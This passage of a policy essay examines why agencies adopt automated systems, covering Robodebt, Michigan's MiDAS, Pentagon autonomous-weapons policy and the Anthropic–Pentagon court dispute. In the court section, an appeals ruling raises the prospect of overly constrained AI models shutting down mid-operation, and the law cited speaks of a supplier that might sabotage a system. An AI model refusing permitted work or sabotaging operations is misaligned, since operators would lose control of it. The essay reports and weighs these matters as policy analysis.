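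CBP and the Australian officials also concealed different things. CBP left most of its costs out of its reported cost per flight hour, which made expansion look cheap. The Australian officials hid a legal problem that threatened a saving. Their department could not keep the recovered money, which was a saving for the government, so revenue in the narrow sense was not its motive either.

Ministers kept Robodebt going once they had it. The Australian Government's *Government Response* describes it as a budget measure that one government introduced, the next expanded and a third defended until the last minute. The party that wrote this had been in opposition throughout, but the sequence is accurate. A promised saving becomes part of the budget forecast, and a minister who abandons it has to find the money elsewhere.

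### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan made a similar mistake. In October 2013 its Unemployment Insurance Agency replaced a 30-year-old mainframe with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). The stated aims included better service, more accurate data and lower operating costs, according to Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017).

MiDAS could automatically find that a person had committed fraud. The federal appeals ruling in Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) explains that failing to return a questionnaire or choosing certain multiple-choice answers could lead to a finding of fraud. The program also relied on averaged quarterly wages, which the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported had played a part in 72 percent of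 the findings the agency reversed in one group of cases.

The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in August 2015. An early review found that 93 percent of the findings it covered were wrong, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported, and people still often quote that figure for the whole system. The final review is in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It covered 62,784 cases in which people had not appealed:

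| How the agency had decided | Cases | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Together these come to about 44,000 reversals, or 70 percent. In most of these cases, the person had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. MiDAS was therefore better at spotting overpayments than at judging intent, although the severe penalties were based on intent. Investigators reduced the error rate but still approved thousands of false accusations. Their cases may have been easier or harder than the others, so the difference in error rates does not measure exactly how much human review helped.

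The agency refunded $20.8 million, and in January 2024 a court approved a further $20 million settlement, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

Revenue is an obvious suspect, because interest and penalties went into a special account that the agency administered. Gielczyk (2019), in *Contingent Fund, Penalty and Interest Account*, a paper for the state legislature, gives its finances (in millions of dollars):

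| Fiscal year | Revenue | Spending | Year-end balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | 16.7 | 32.4 | 3.1 |
| 2012–13 | 26.7 | 1.9 | 35.1 |
| 2013–14 | 29.4 | 1.1 | 63.5 |
| 2014–15 | 47.7 | 1.1 | 110.0 |
| 2015–16 | 61.0 | 11.6 | 159.5 |
| 2016–17 | 31.2 | 30.7 | 159.9 |
| 2017–18 | 44.5 | 44.4 | 160.1 |

MiDAS cannot explain all of the account's growth from $3.1 million to $160.1 million. The account already held $35.1 million before MiDAS started, and it had grown partly because the state had almost stopped spending from it. Some of the revenue also came from employers who paid their contributions late, and Gielczyk notes that nobody knows how much came from people whom MiDAS had wrongly accused. Still, annual revenue more than doubled in the three years after 2012–13. It peaked the year after the agency stopped its automated findings, probably because collecting penalties takes time.

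Until 2015 the state could spend the account only on running the unemployment agency. The agency used only about $1 million of it a year because federal money covered most of its costs, so this rule probably gave it less reason to want penalties than it would have otherwise. The legislature then opened the account to job training, which took $40.9 million in 2017–18. Some of this replaced money from the state's general budget. The revenue therefore seems to have been more useful to the agency's sponsor than to the agency, and it probably explains the state's slow response to the errors better than it explains the decision to buy MiDAS.

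A later state audit also counts against the idea that officials built MiDAS to collect as much money as possible. Michigan Capitol Confidential reports that the agency calculated fraud penalties too low at least half the time, and may have missed $840 million, because it had programmed the software incorrectly. An agency eager for penalties would probably have noticed the error, although officials had reason to be less eager after the scandal.

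The evidence for the other motives is mixed. The state laid off many of the agency's staff as software took over their work, so headcount fell rather than grew. Savings may have mattered more. The share of jobless people who got benefits fell from 40 percent to 27 percent by 2019. Steve Gray, who had helped expose the false findings as an advocate for claimants and took over the agency that year, told Bridge Michigan that the low rate "was baked into the system". But Governor Rick Snyder had signed laws restricting eligibility two years before MiDAS began, so the software does not explain the whole decline. A wish to please him is at least a plausible motive.

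Michigan produced much less evidence about motive than Australia did. The state reviewed tens of thousands of cases in order to correct them, and the official in charge said she wanted to fix the problems, "not to place blame or take credit". This focus helped claimants waiting for refunds, but the review did not question anyone under oath about why the agency had trusted the software.

### A system that worked, and recent audits of AI

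The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has the same financial incentive as the officials behind Robodebt and MiDAS, but its fraud software has a better record. Its Return Review Program looks for suspicious tax returns before the government pays refunds. GAO reported in *Tax Fraud and Noncompliance* (2018) that, by the IRS's count, the program had stopped more than $6.5 billion in invalid refunds in just under three years. GAO recommended that the IRS look for more ways to use the program.

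That total does not show how much the software added, because the older system would also have caught some of the fraud. The program also delayed many honest people's refunds. The National Taxpayer Advocate, an office inside the IRS that represents taxpayers, reported in 2018 that about four fifths of the returns held for suspected fraud other than identity theft were legitimate. But honest taxpayers usually complain within weeks if a refund is late, and the IRS can release the money. The agencies using Robodebt and MiDAS pursued people over past payments, sometimes years later, when those people had lost the records that could clear them. An agency that wants to save money can end up with a useful system if mistakes come to light quickly and officials have to correct them.

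Recent audits of AI are mostly about safeguards. *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office*, published by Australia's auditor-general in February 2025, examined the agency whose data Robodebt had used. The tax office had 43 AI models in use and had not completed its own data ethics assessments for 74 percent of them. In January 2026 the inspector general for US Veterans Affairs warned that its health service had no formal way to track risks to patients from the chatbots its clinicians were using. These findings resemble the gaps in the federal inventories, but the auditors confirmed them by examining the agencies rather than inferring them from blank fields.

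Missing safeguards are weak evidence of motive, because an agency rushing to help patients might neglect them as readily as one rushing to look modern. The border audit revealed more about motive because the auditors compared what CBP had promised with what it got, then found that it planned to buy more. Auditors could do the same for AI by asking each agency for its original business case, the full cost since then, and any plans to expand.

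## When agencies hold back, and what could make them

An audit can show that an agency plans to expand a system that does not work, but the audit alone rarely stops the expansion. What would stop it depends on why the agency adopted the system.

If need drives adoption, an armed service will hold back only if its rivals do, and perhaps not even then. Suppose a country gains 10 if only it has an autonomous weapon, loses 10 if only its rival has one, and loses 3 to accidents whenever it has one. If both countries hold back, each gets 0. If both adopt, the advantages cancel out and each gets −3. If only one adopts, it gets 7 and its rival gets −10. Adopting is therefore better for each country whatever its rival does, so both adopt, even though both would be better off if neither did.

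Two rival countries can escape an arms race if each would quickly notice and copy the other's weapon, because a head start would then be worth less. If it were worth only 2, adopting alone would yield −1, and a country that trusted its rival to hold back would hold back too. A civilian benefits office has no enemy to match, so if it adopts systems because it needs them, good evidence that a system fails should be enough to make it hold back.

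If a military service adopts autonomous systems in order to grow, a promise from China would change little, because the service would still want the money and the new command. The sponsor would have to change what it rewards.

If inertia governs agencies' decisions about autonomous systems, they already show a good deal of restraint, though nobody chose it. Pilots' resistance kept the Air Force's drone fleet small for decades, then gave way within about two years after Defense Secretary Robert Gates dismissed the service's leaders in the middle of two wars. Anyone relying on that resistance to keep armed drones rare would have had little warning.

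### Weapons held back in the Second World War

The political scientist Jeffrey Legro studied wartime restraint in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995). Before the Second World War, governments had widely condemned surprise submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians, and poison gas. The main powers went on to attack merchant ships and bomb civilians on an enormous scale, but Germany, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States never used gas against one another in battle.

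Legro compared three explanations for these choices: military advantage, the strength of international rules, and each service's culture, meaning its settled beliefs about how to fight. He found that culture predicted the choices best. He identified each culture from prewar plans, manuals and exercises, which avoids the circular reasoning of explanations based on a service's "essence".

Submarines are his strongest case because the rule was so clear. Under a 1936 agreement that Germany had joined, a submarine had to ensure the safety of a merchant ship's crew before sinking the ship. The German navy had prepared its submarines to attack trade and pressed Hitler to lift his early limits, which eroded within months. The Royal Navy saw submarines mainly as support for the battle fleet. Its submarines followed the rules until Germany invaded Norway in April 1940, although ships carrying iron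 ore to Germany would have been valuable targets.

Culture could also restrain a leader. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military planners to consider using gas against Germany. They advised against it, and he gave way, grumbling that he could not fight "the parsons and the warriors at the same time".

Fear of retaliation also discouraged the use of gas, which is compatible with Legro's explanation. Culture is also not entirely separate from need, since officers who had seen gas drift back over their own trenches in the First World War had sound reasons to dislike it. With so few cases, it is hard to say how much each influence contributed.

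War can also end restraint quickly. The United States had championed the submarine rule, but within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor its navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. If Legro is right, whether restraint lasts depends largely on what officers train for in peacetime. The Autonomous Warfare Command will produce officers who have trained for little except drone warfare, and they are unlikely to share the pilots' reluctance.

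### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main written restraint on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". It also requires a legal review and realistic tests of whether the weapon behaves as its operators expect.

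A weapon that would choose and attack targets on its own needs senior officials' approval twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition. The deputy defense secretary can waive these reviews if the military need is urgent.

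Some weapons are exempt from the senior reviews. The main exemption covers weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attack while an operator supervises. This makes sense because a person may be too slow to pick out each incoming missile. But the operator may also be too slow to stop a mistaken attack. In 2003 American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three airmen. *The New Iron Triangle*, by the advocacy group ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation), blames the shootdowns on operators' excessive trust in automation and their lack of tools and training to intervene.

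The directive requires named officials to sign off on an autonomous weapon, which gives them a reason to ask whether it works. It does not forbid such weapons, even ones that attack people, or require a person to approve each target. The sign-off is useful if the department adopts weapons because it needs them, but it is a weaker check if the department adopts them to grow, because the officials who sign belong to the department that wants the weapon. One of those officials is the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, who said he would take money from traditional weapons to buy cheap autonomous ones.

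The directive is policy, not law, so the defense secretary can rewrite it. Congress has required the Pentagon to report changes within 30 days but has not required the reviews themselves. President Trump ordered yearly reviews in June 2026, so the 2023 text is a poor guide to what the rule will be when most of today's drone programs reach the second review.

### Testing, and half as many testers

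The quality of the reviews depends on the quality of the test results that officials see. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because the military services had been evaluating their own systems. The services still run most of the tests, but the office approves the test plans for major programs and reports to both Congress and the defense secretary.

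An early case shows how this can make an agency hold back. The Army badly wanted the Sergeant York, an antiaircraft gun whose computer ranked targets for its crew. In 1985 the new office judged that the gun did not protect troops effectively, and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled it after the Army had spent about $1.8 billion.

In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. The Pentagon expected to save $300 million a year, about 0.03 percent of a budget near $1 trillion. Hegseth argued that much of the office's work was redundant and went beyond what the law required. His argument has some merit. A late demand for one more test can delay equipment that troops need, and an office that builds its reputation by finding faults has little incentive to say it has tested enough.

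Critics such as Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, replied that fewer testers would mean more faulty weapons in soldiers' hands. Their argument is stronger, at least for autonomous systems, because the services could run every test themselves but the tests would not be independent. The Army, for example, was still publishing praise for its pairing of Apaches and Shadow drones after it had decided to end the program.

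AI also needs more testing than older equipment does. Steckler reports that the best software for recognizing objects performs roughly 30 percent worse on the small computers a drone can carry than in the laboratory. US Marines fooled one AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. Repairs can also introduce new faults, so tests done before an update are weak evidence of how the software will perform after it. When engineers trained self-driving cars on crash data, the cars swerved violently enough to cause more crashes.

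ARI wants Congress to require a certificate of reliability before the military deploys any AI system, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's certificates for aircraft. It points out that Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, delivered war-planning tools within months by putting security staff on the same team as the programmers, but this is a single success and involved planning software rather than weapons. ARI does not mention that the aviation agency let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. ARI's proposal would also have vendors certify their own testing, which repeats the weakness that led Congress to create the Pentagon's test office.

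Independent testing should be almost enough on its own when an agency adopts a system because it needs it, since the agency will want to know whether the system works. If the agency is trying to grow, the results have to reach someone outside it who controls the money, as they did with the Sergeant York.

### Controlling the companies that know how

Testers and reviewers inside government also have to judge products that private companies understand much better than government staff do. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, argue that a government cannot get the most out of expert suppliers and control them tightly at the same time. Strict rules hamper the companies whose skill the government needs, but under loose control those companies may refuse to build what it wants or let the technology reach its rivals.

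In their theory, fast technical progress makes officials value the companies' competence more, and strong foreign rivalry makes them value control more. The two pressures together determine how a government deals with its suppliers:

| Technical change | Rivalry | Predicted approach | US example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | Build expertise together with companies | 1990s |
| Fast | Moderate | Let companies largely regulate themselves | 2000s to mid-2010s |
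| Moderate | Strong | Build expertise inside government | Mid to late 2010s |
| Fast | Strong | Rely on companies, under strict rules | Early 2020s |

Johansen and Kruck measure rivalry partly by military spending. The United States spent about seven times as much as China in 2010 but only 3.7 times as much in 2015. They measure technical change partly by patents, and the number of AI patents worldwide rose by 63 percent from 2021 to 2022. They expect no approach to last, because each leaves officials without something they want, and their dissatisfaction leads to another reform. They also show that the shifts do not follow changes of party, since building expertise inside government began under Obama and peaked in Trump's first term.

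The theory describes the dilemma well, but the evidence for its timetable is thin because it covers only four periods in one country. Some of the classification is also doubtful. Johansen and Kruck treat the late 2010s as a time of moderate technical change because patenting leveled off, but the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, was developed in those years. They also list Directive 3000.09 among that period's efforts to build expertise inside government, although it is a set of rules issued in 2012.

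### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The theory helps to explain a dispute in which the supplier, not the government, wanted restraint. Anthropic makes the AI model Claude, which American defense and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in the company's favor in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), but the facts below come mainly from the part of the order that the court described as undisputed.

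Anthropic's terms for military users had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In July 2025 the Pentagon nonetheless awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall it asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

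In Johansen and Kruck's terms, carrying out the first threat would give up a supplier's competence to keep control, and the second threat was an attempt to have both. Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing business with the company.

The Pentagon's case rests on the principle, shared by many of its critics, that elected governments rather than companies should decide how a country fights. The law already limits what the armed forces may do. If each supplier could add its own limits, a commander would have to know the terms of service of every program in use, and a company could insist on its reading of them during an operation. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. Before the dispute,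 Johansen and Kruck had also warned that relying heavily on private experts gives unelected people power over security.

Anthropic answered that it was describing its product's limits, not second-guessing the military. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and the company argued that surveillance law did not account for what AI can do with data about Americans. It said it had never objected to a particular military operation, and it offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. Its restrictions were also purely contractual, since Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms.

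Hegseth had relied on two laws, so two courts heard the case, and they reached opposite results. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and it mainly argued that it could no longer trust the company. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to pick another vendor. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

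On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had raised the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail. The court also rejected the retaliation claim.

The judges disagreed over whether a supply-chain risk has to involve bad intentions. The law refers to someone who might "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a system. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority considered the company's actions and not its motives. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had aimed the law at hostile actors who work by deception. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical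 Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at a hearing in May.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

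Budget growth explains little of this dispute, because the Pentagon gained no money by dropping a supplier. James Q. Wilson's idea of agency independence fits much better, since the Pentagon refused to share control over its own work. Mission need can explain why the department wanted unrestricted use, but it less easily explains why the department went beyond changing suppliers. The department was giving up a model that had helped speed up Maven's targeting. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable".

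A supplier's restraint is an unreliable check in any case. Google's departure from Maven in 2018 did not stop the project, because Palantir was willing to do the work. One company's refusal can delay a system or draw attention to it, but can prevent it only if no competitor is able and willing to take over. If the designation stands, companies will also have a strong reason not to ask for limits. Some may avoid defense work instead, which would deprive the Pentagon of some of the competence it wants.

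### The Geneva decision

Other countries' weapons are the main argument against holding back, so an agreement among rivals would remove more of the pressure than any domestic rule could. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that on November 21, 2026, after a week of UN-backed talks in Geneva, governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028. They did not decide whether it would be binding.

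Around 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). Brazil and six other countries proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. The talks take place under a convention on conventional weapons that 128 countries have ratified, and its members decide by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the weaker outcome a "significant achievement", while campaigners said governments had put off the decision for another two years.

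The countries building the most capable weapons are the ones that would have to accept limits, and the consensus rule at least keeps them in the negotiations. A treaty among seventy small countries would not reassure the Pentagon about China.

Checking compliance would be harder still. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether a software update has let a piloted drone choose its own targets. In the earlier example, restraint held only when each side could quickly notice the other's weapon. An accord would probably work better if it limited things that inspectors or opponents can observe, such as where the weapons operate or what kinds of target they attack.

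Mutual restraint is possible without a treaty. The United States did not ratify the 1925 ban on using poison gas until 1975, but it held back from using gas throughout the Second World War. Its military disliked the weapon, and the enemy could retaliate. Armed forces that are creating drone commands and promoting drone officers are much less averse to drones than the US military was to gas.

### Changing what agencies are rewarded for

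If growth drives adoption, the most direct remedy is to keep an agency's budget from rising when it adopts a new system. Congress could make an agency give up something of equal cost for each new autonomous system, which would bring θ, the weight AI carries in claims for a bigger budget, close to zero. The histories suggest that this works. The Air Force lost some of its interest in its Vietnam drones once the National Reconnaissance Office stopped paying for them, and the services gave Replicator little when it had no money of its own.

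But the same remedy makes inertia worse. An air force that must choose between a drone and a fighter may protect the fighter, even if the drone is the better buy. A sponsor could reduce this danger by letting the agency keep part of any savings that an outside auditor confirms, provided it spends the money on the service it exists to deliver.

Expiry dates address a different part of the problem, which is that programs usually continue unless somebody acts to end them. If the authority to use a system lapses after, say, three years, the program ends by default, so the agency has to come back with results. The record of such "sunset" laws is mixed. Colorado passed one for its state agencies in 1976, and about 35 other states followed within five years. Several later gave up because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few important agencies. But Congress let an FBI power to collect business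 records lapse in March 2020 when it could not agree on terms for renewal. An expiry date seems to matter when legislators are already divided, but it seems to become a formality if they are not paying attention.

Agencies can also avoid a deadline that applies only to AI labeled high-impact by dropping the label, as some may have done. A cutoff in the system's funding would be harder to avoid this way.

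Rival agencies are useful critics because they know where to look for faults, as the Army and the Air Force did with each other's missiles. A sponsor that wanted this criticism without paying for a second missile could give one service's specialists a small budget to jam, deceive and shoot down another service's drones, and have them report the results to Congress. Steckler recommends investing in red-teaming, which means paying people to attack a system to find its weaknesses, though he does not say rivals should do it. The critics' own service would not depend on the drone's success for its growth, and the critics would gain standing by finding real faults. They might exaggerate, so the drones' owners would need a right of reply. The Autonomous Warfare Command could make this arrangement harder if it absorbs the people best able to criticize its purchases.

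Funding conditions are the strongest tool, since an agency cannot spend money that Congress withholds. They can still fail if the agency can meet them just by submitting a document. For fiscal 2007, Congress withheld $950 million for border security equipment, including the virtual fence, until the Department of Homeland Security produced an acceptable spending plan, but the fence still failed. A condition tied to performance would have been harder to meet with paperwork alone. For example, Congress might pay for 100 drones now and release the money for the next 5,000 only if independent testers find that at least 70 percent of the first batch hit their targets despite jamming.

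That assumes legislators want to know. Members of Congress protected the Littoral Combat Ship despite plenty of evidence against it. Conditions also have to be written into law, and the large sums the Pentagon has sought through reconciliation would come with fewer instructions than regular appropriations do.

### When restraint costs lives

All of these remedies take time, and people can die in the meantime. Before 2008, commanders in Iraq wanted far more drone surveillance than they got, and some troops presumably died because they didn't have it. A country could also lose a war if it adopted autonomous systems more slowly than its enemy.

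Plumb and Horowitz (2025), in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, argue that adopting AI at scale will decide the contest between the American and Chinese militaries. They object to treating useful tools as research projects, and warn that a Pentagon with fewer staff could lack both the people for its old methods and the software for new ones. Their best example is a program to link the military's operations centers, which was widely criticized at first but had a basic working version 18 months later and spread worldwide in another six. Plumb used to run the AI office whose demotion they were criticizing, so she had a personal stake in its standing, but the example does not depend on her role.

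Steckler adds that restraint may be impossible to reverse in time. A major war would remove most of the bureaucratic obstacles to military AI, but the military would not immediately have the factories, parts from outside China, or soldiers who had trained with the new machines.

Both arguments are compatible with testing. Plumb and Horowitz reject the idea that speed and responsible use conflict, and Steckler expects troops to use AI widely only if they trust it. Too little testing can be dangerous, as the US Navy found after it entered World War II in 1941. It had hardly tested its main submarine torpedo with live warheads before the war, partly to save money. The torpedoes ran too deep and often failed to explode, and the bureau that had designed them blamed the crews. The Navy took nearly two years to fix the faults, and submariners risked their lives firing defective torpedoes in the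 meantime.

How long a test is worth waiting for depends on the odds that the system works. Suppose a drone has a 70 percent chance of working. Over the coming year, it would save 200 lives if it works and kill 300 people by mistake if it doesn't. Fielding it immediately saves 50 lives on average, since 0.7 × 200 − 0.3 × 300 = 50. A three-month test that reliably shows whether it works gives up a quarter of the benefit but avoids the accidents, so it saves 105 lives on average. A test lasting the full year saves nobody that year. In this example, testing is worth the delay if it takes less than about eight months.

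The calculation changes in a desperate war, when a machine could save many more lives each month and soldiers may reasonably accept one that is barely tested. It also changes for software that accuses people of fraud, where a few months' delay does little harm and mistakes can ruin thousands of households. A single rule for all autonomous systems would therefore be too strict for some and too lax for others. For this reason, the deputy secretary's power to waive reviews in an emergency is a sensible part of Directive 3000.09, but an agency that wants to grow will claim emergencies too often. Congress could make each waiver expire after six months unless independent testers have examined the weapon by then.
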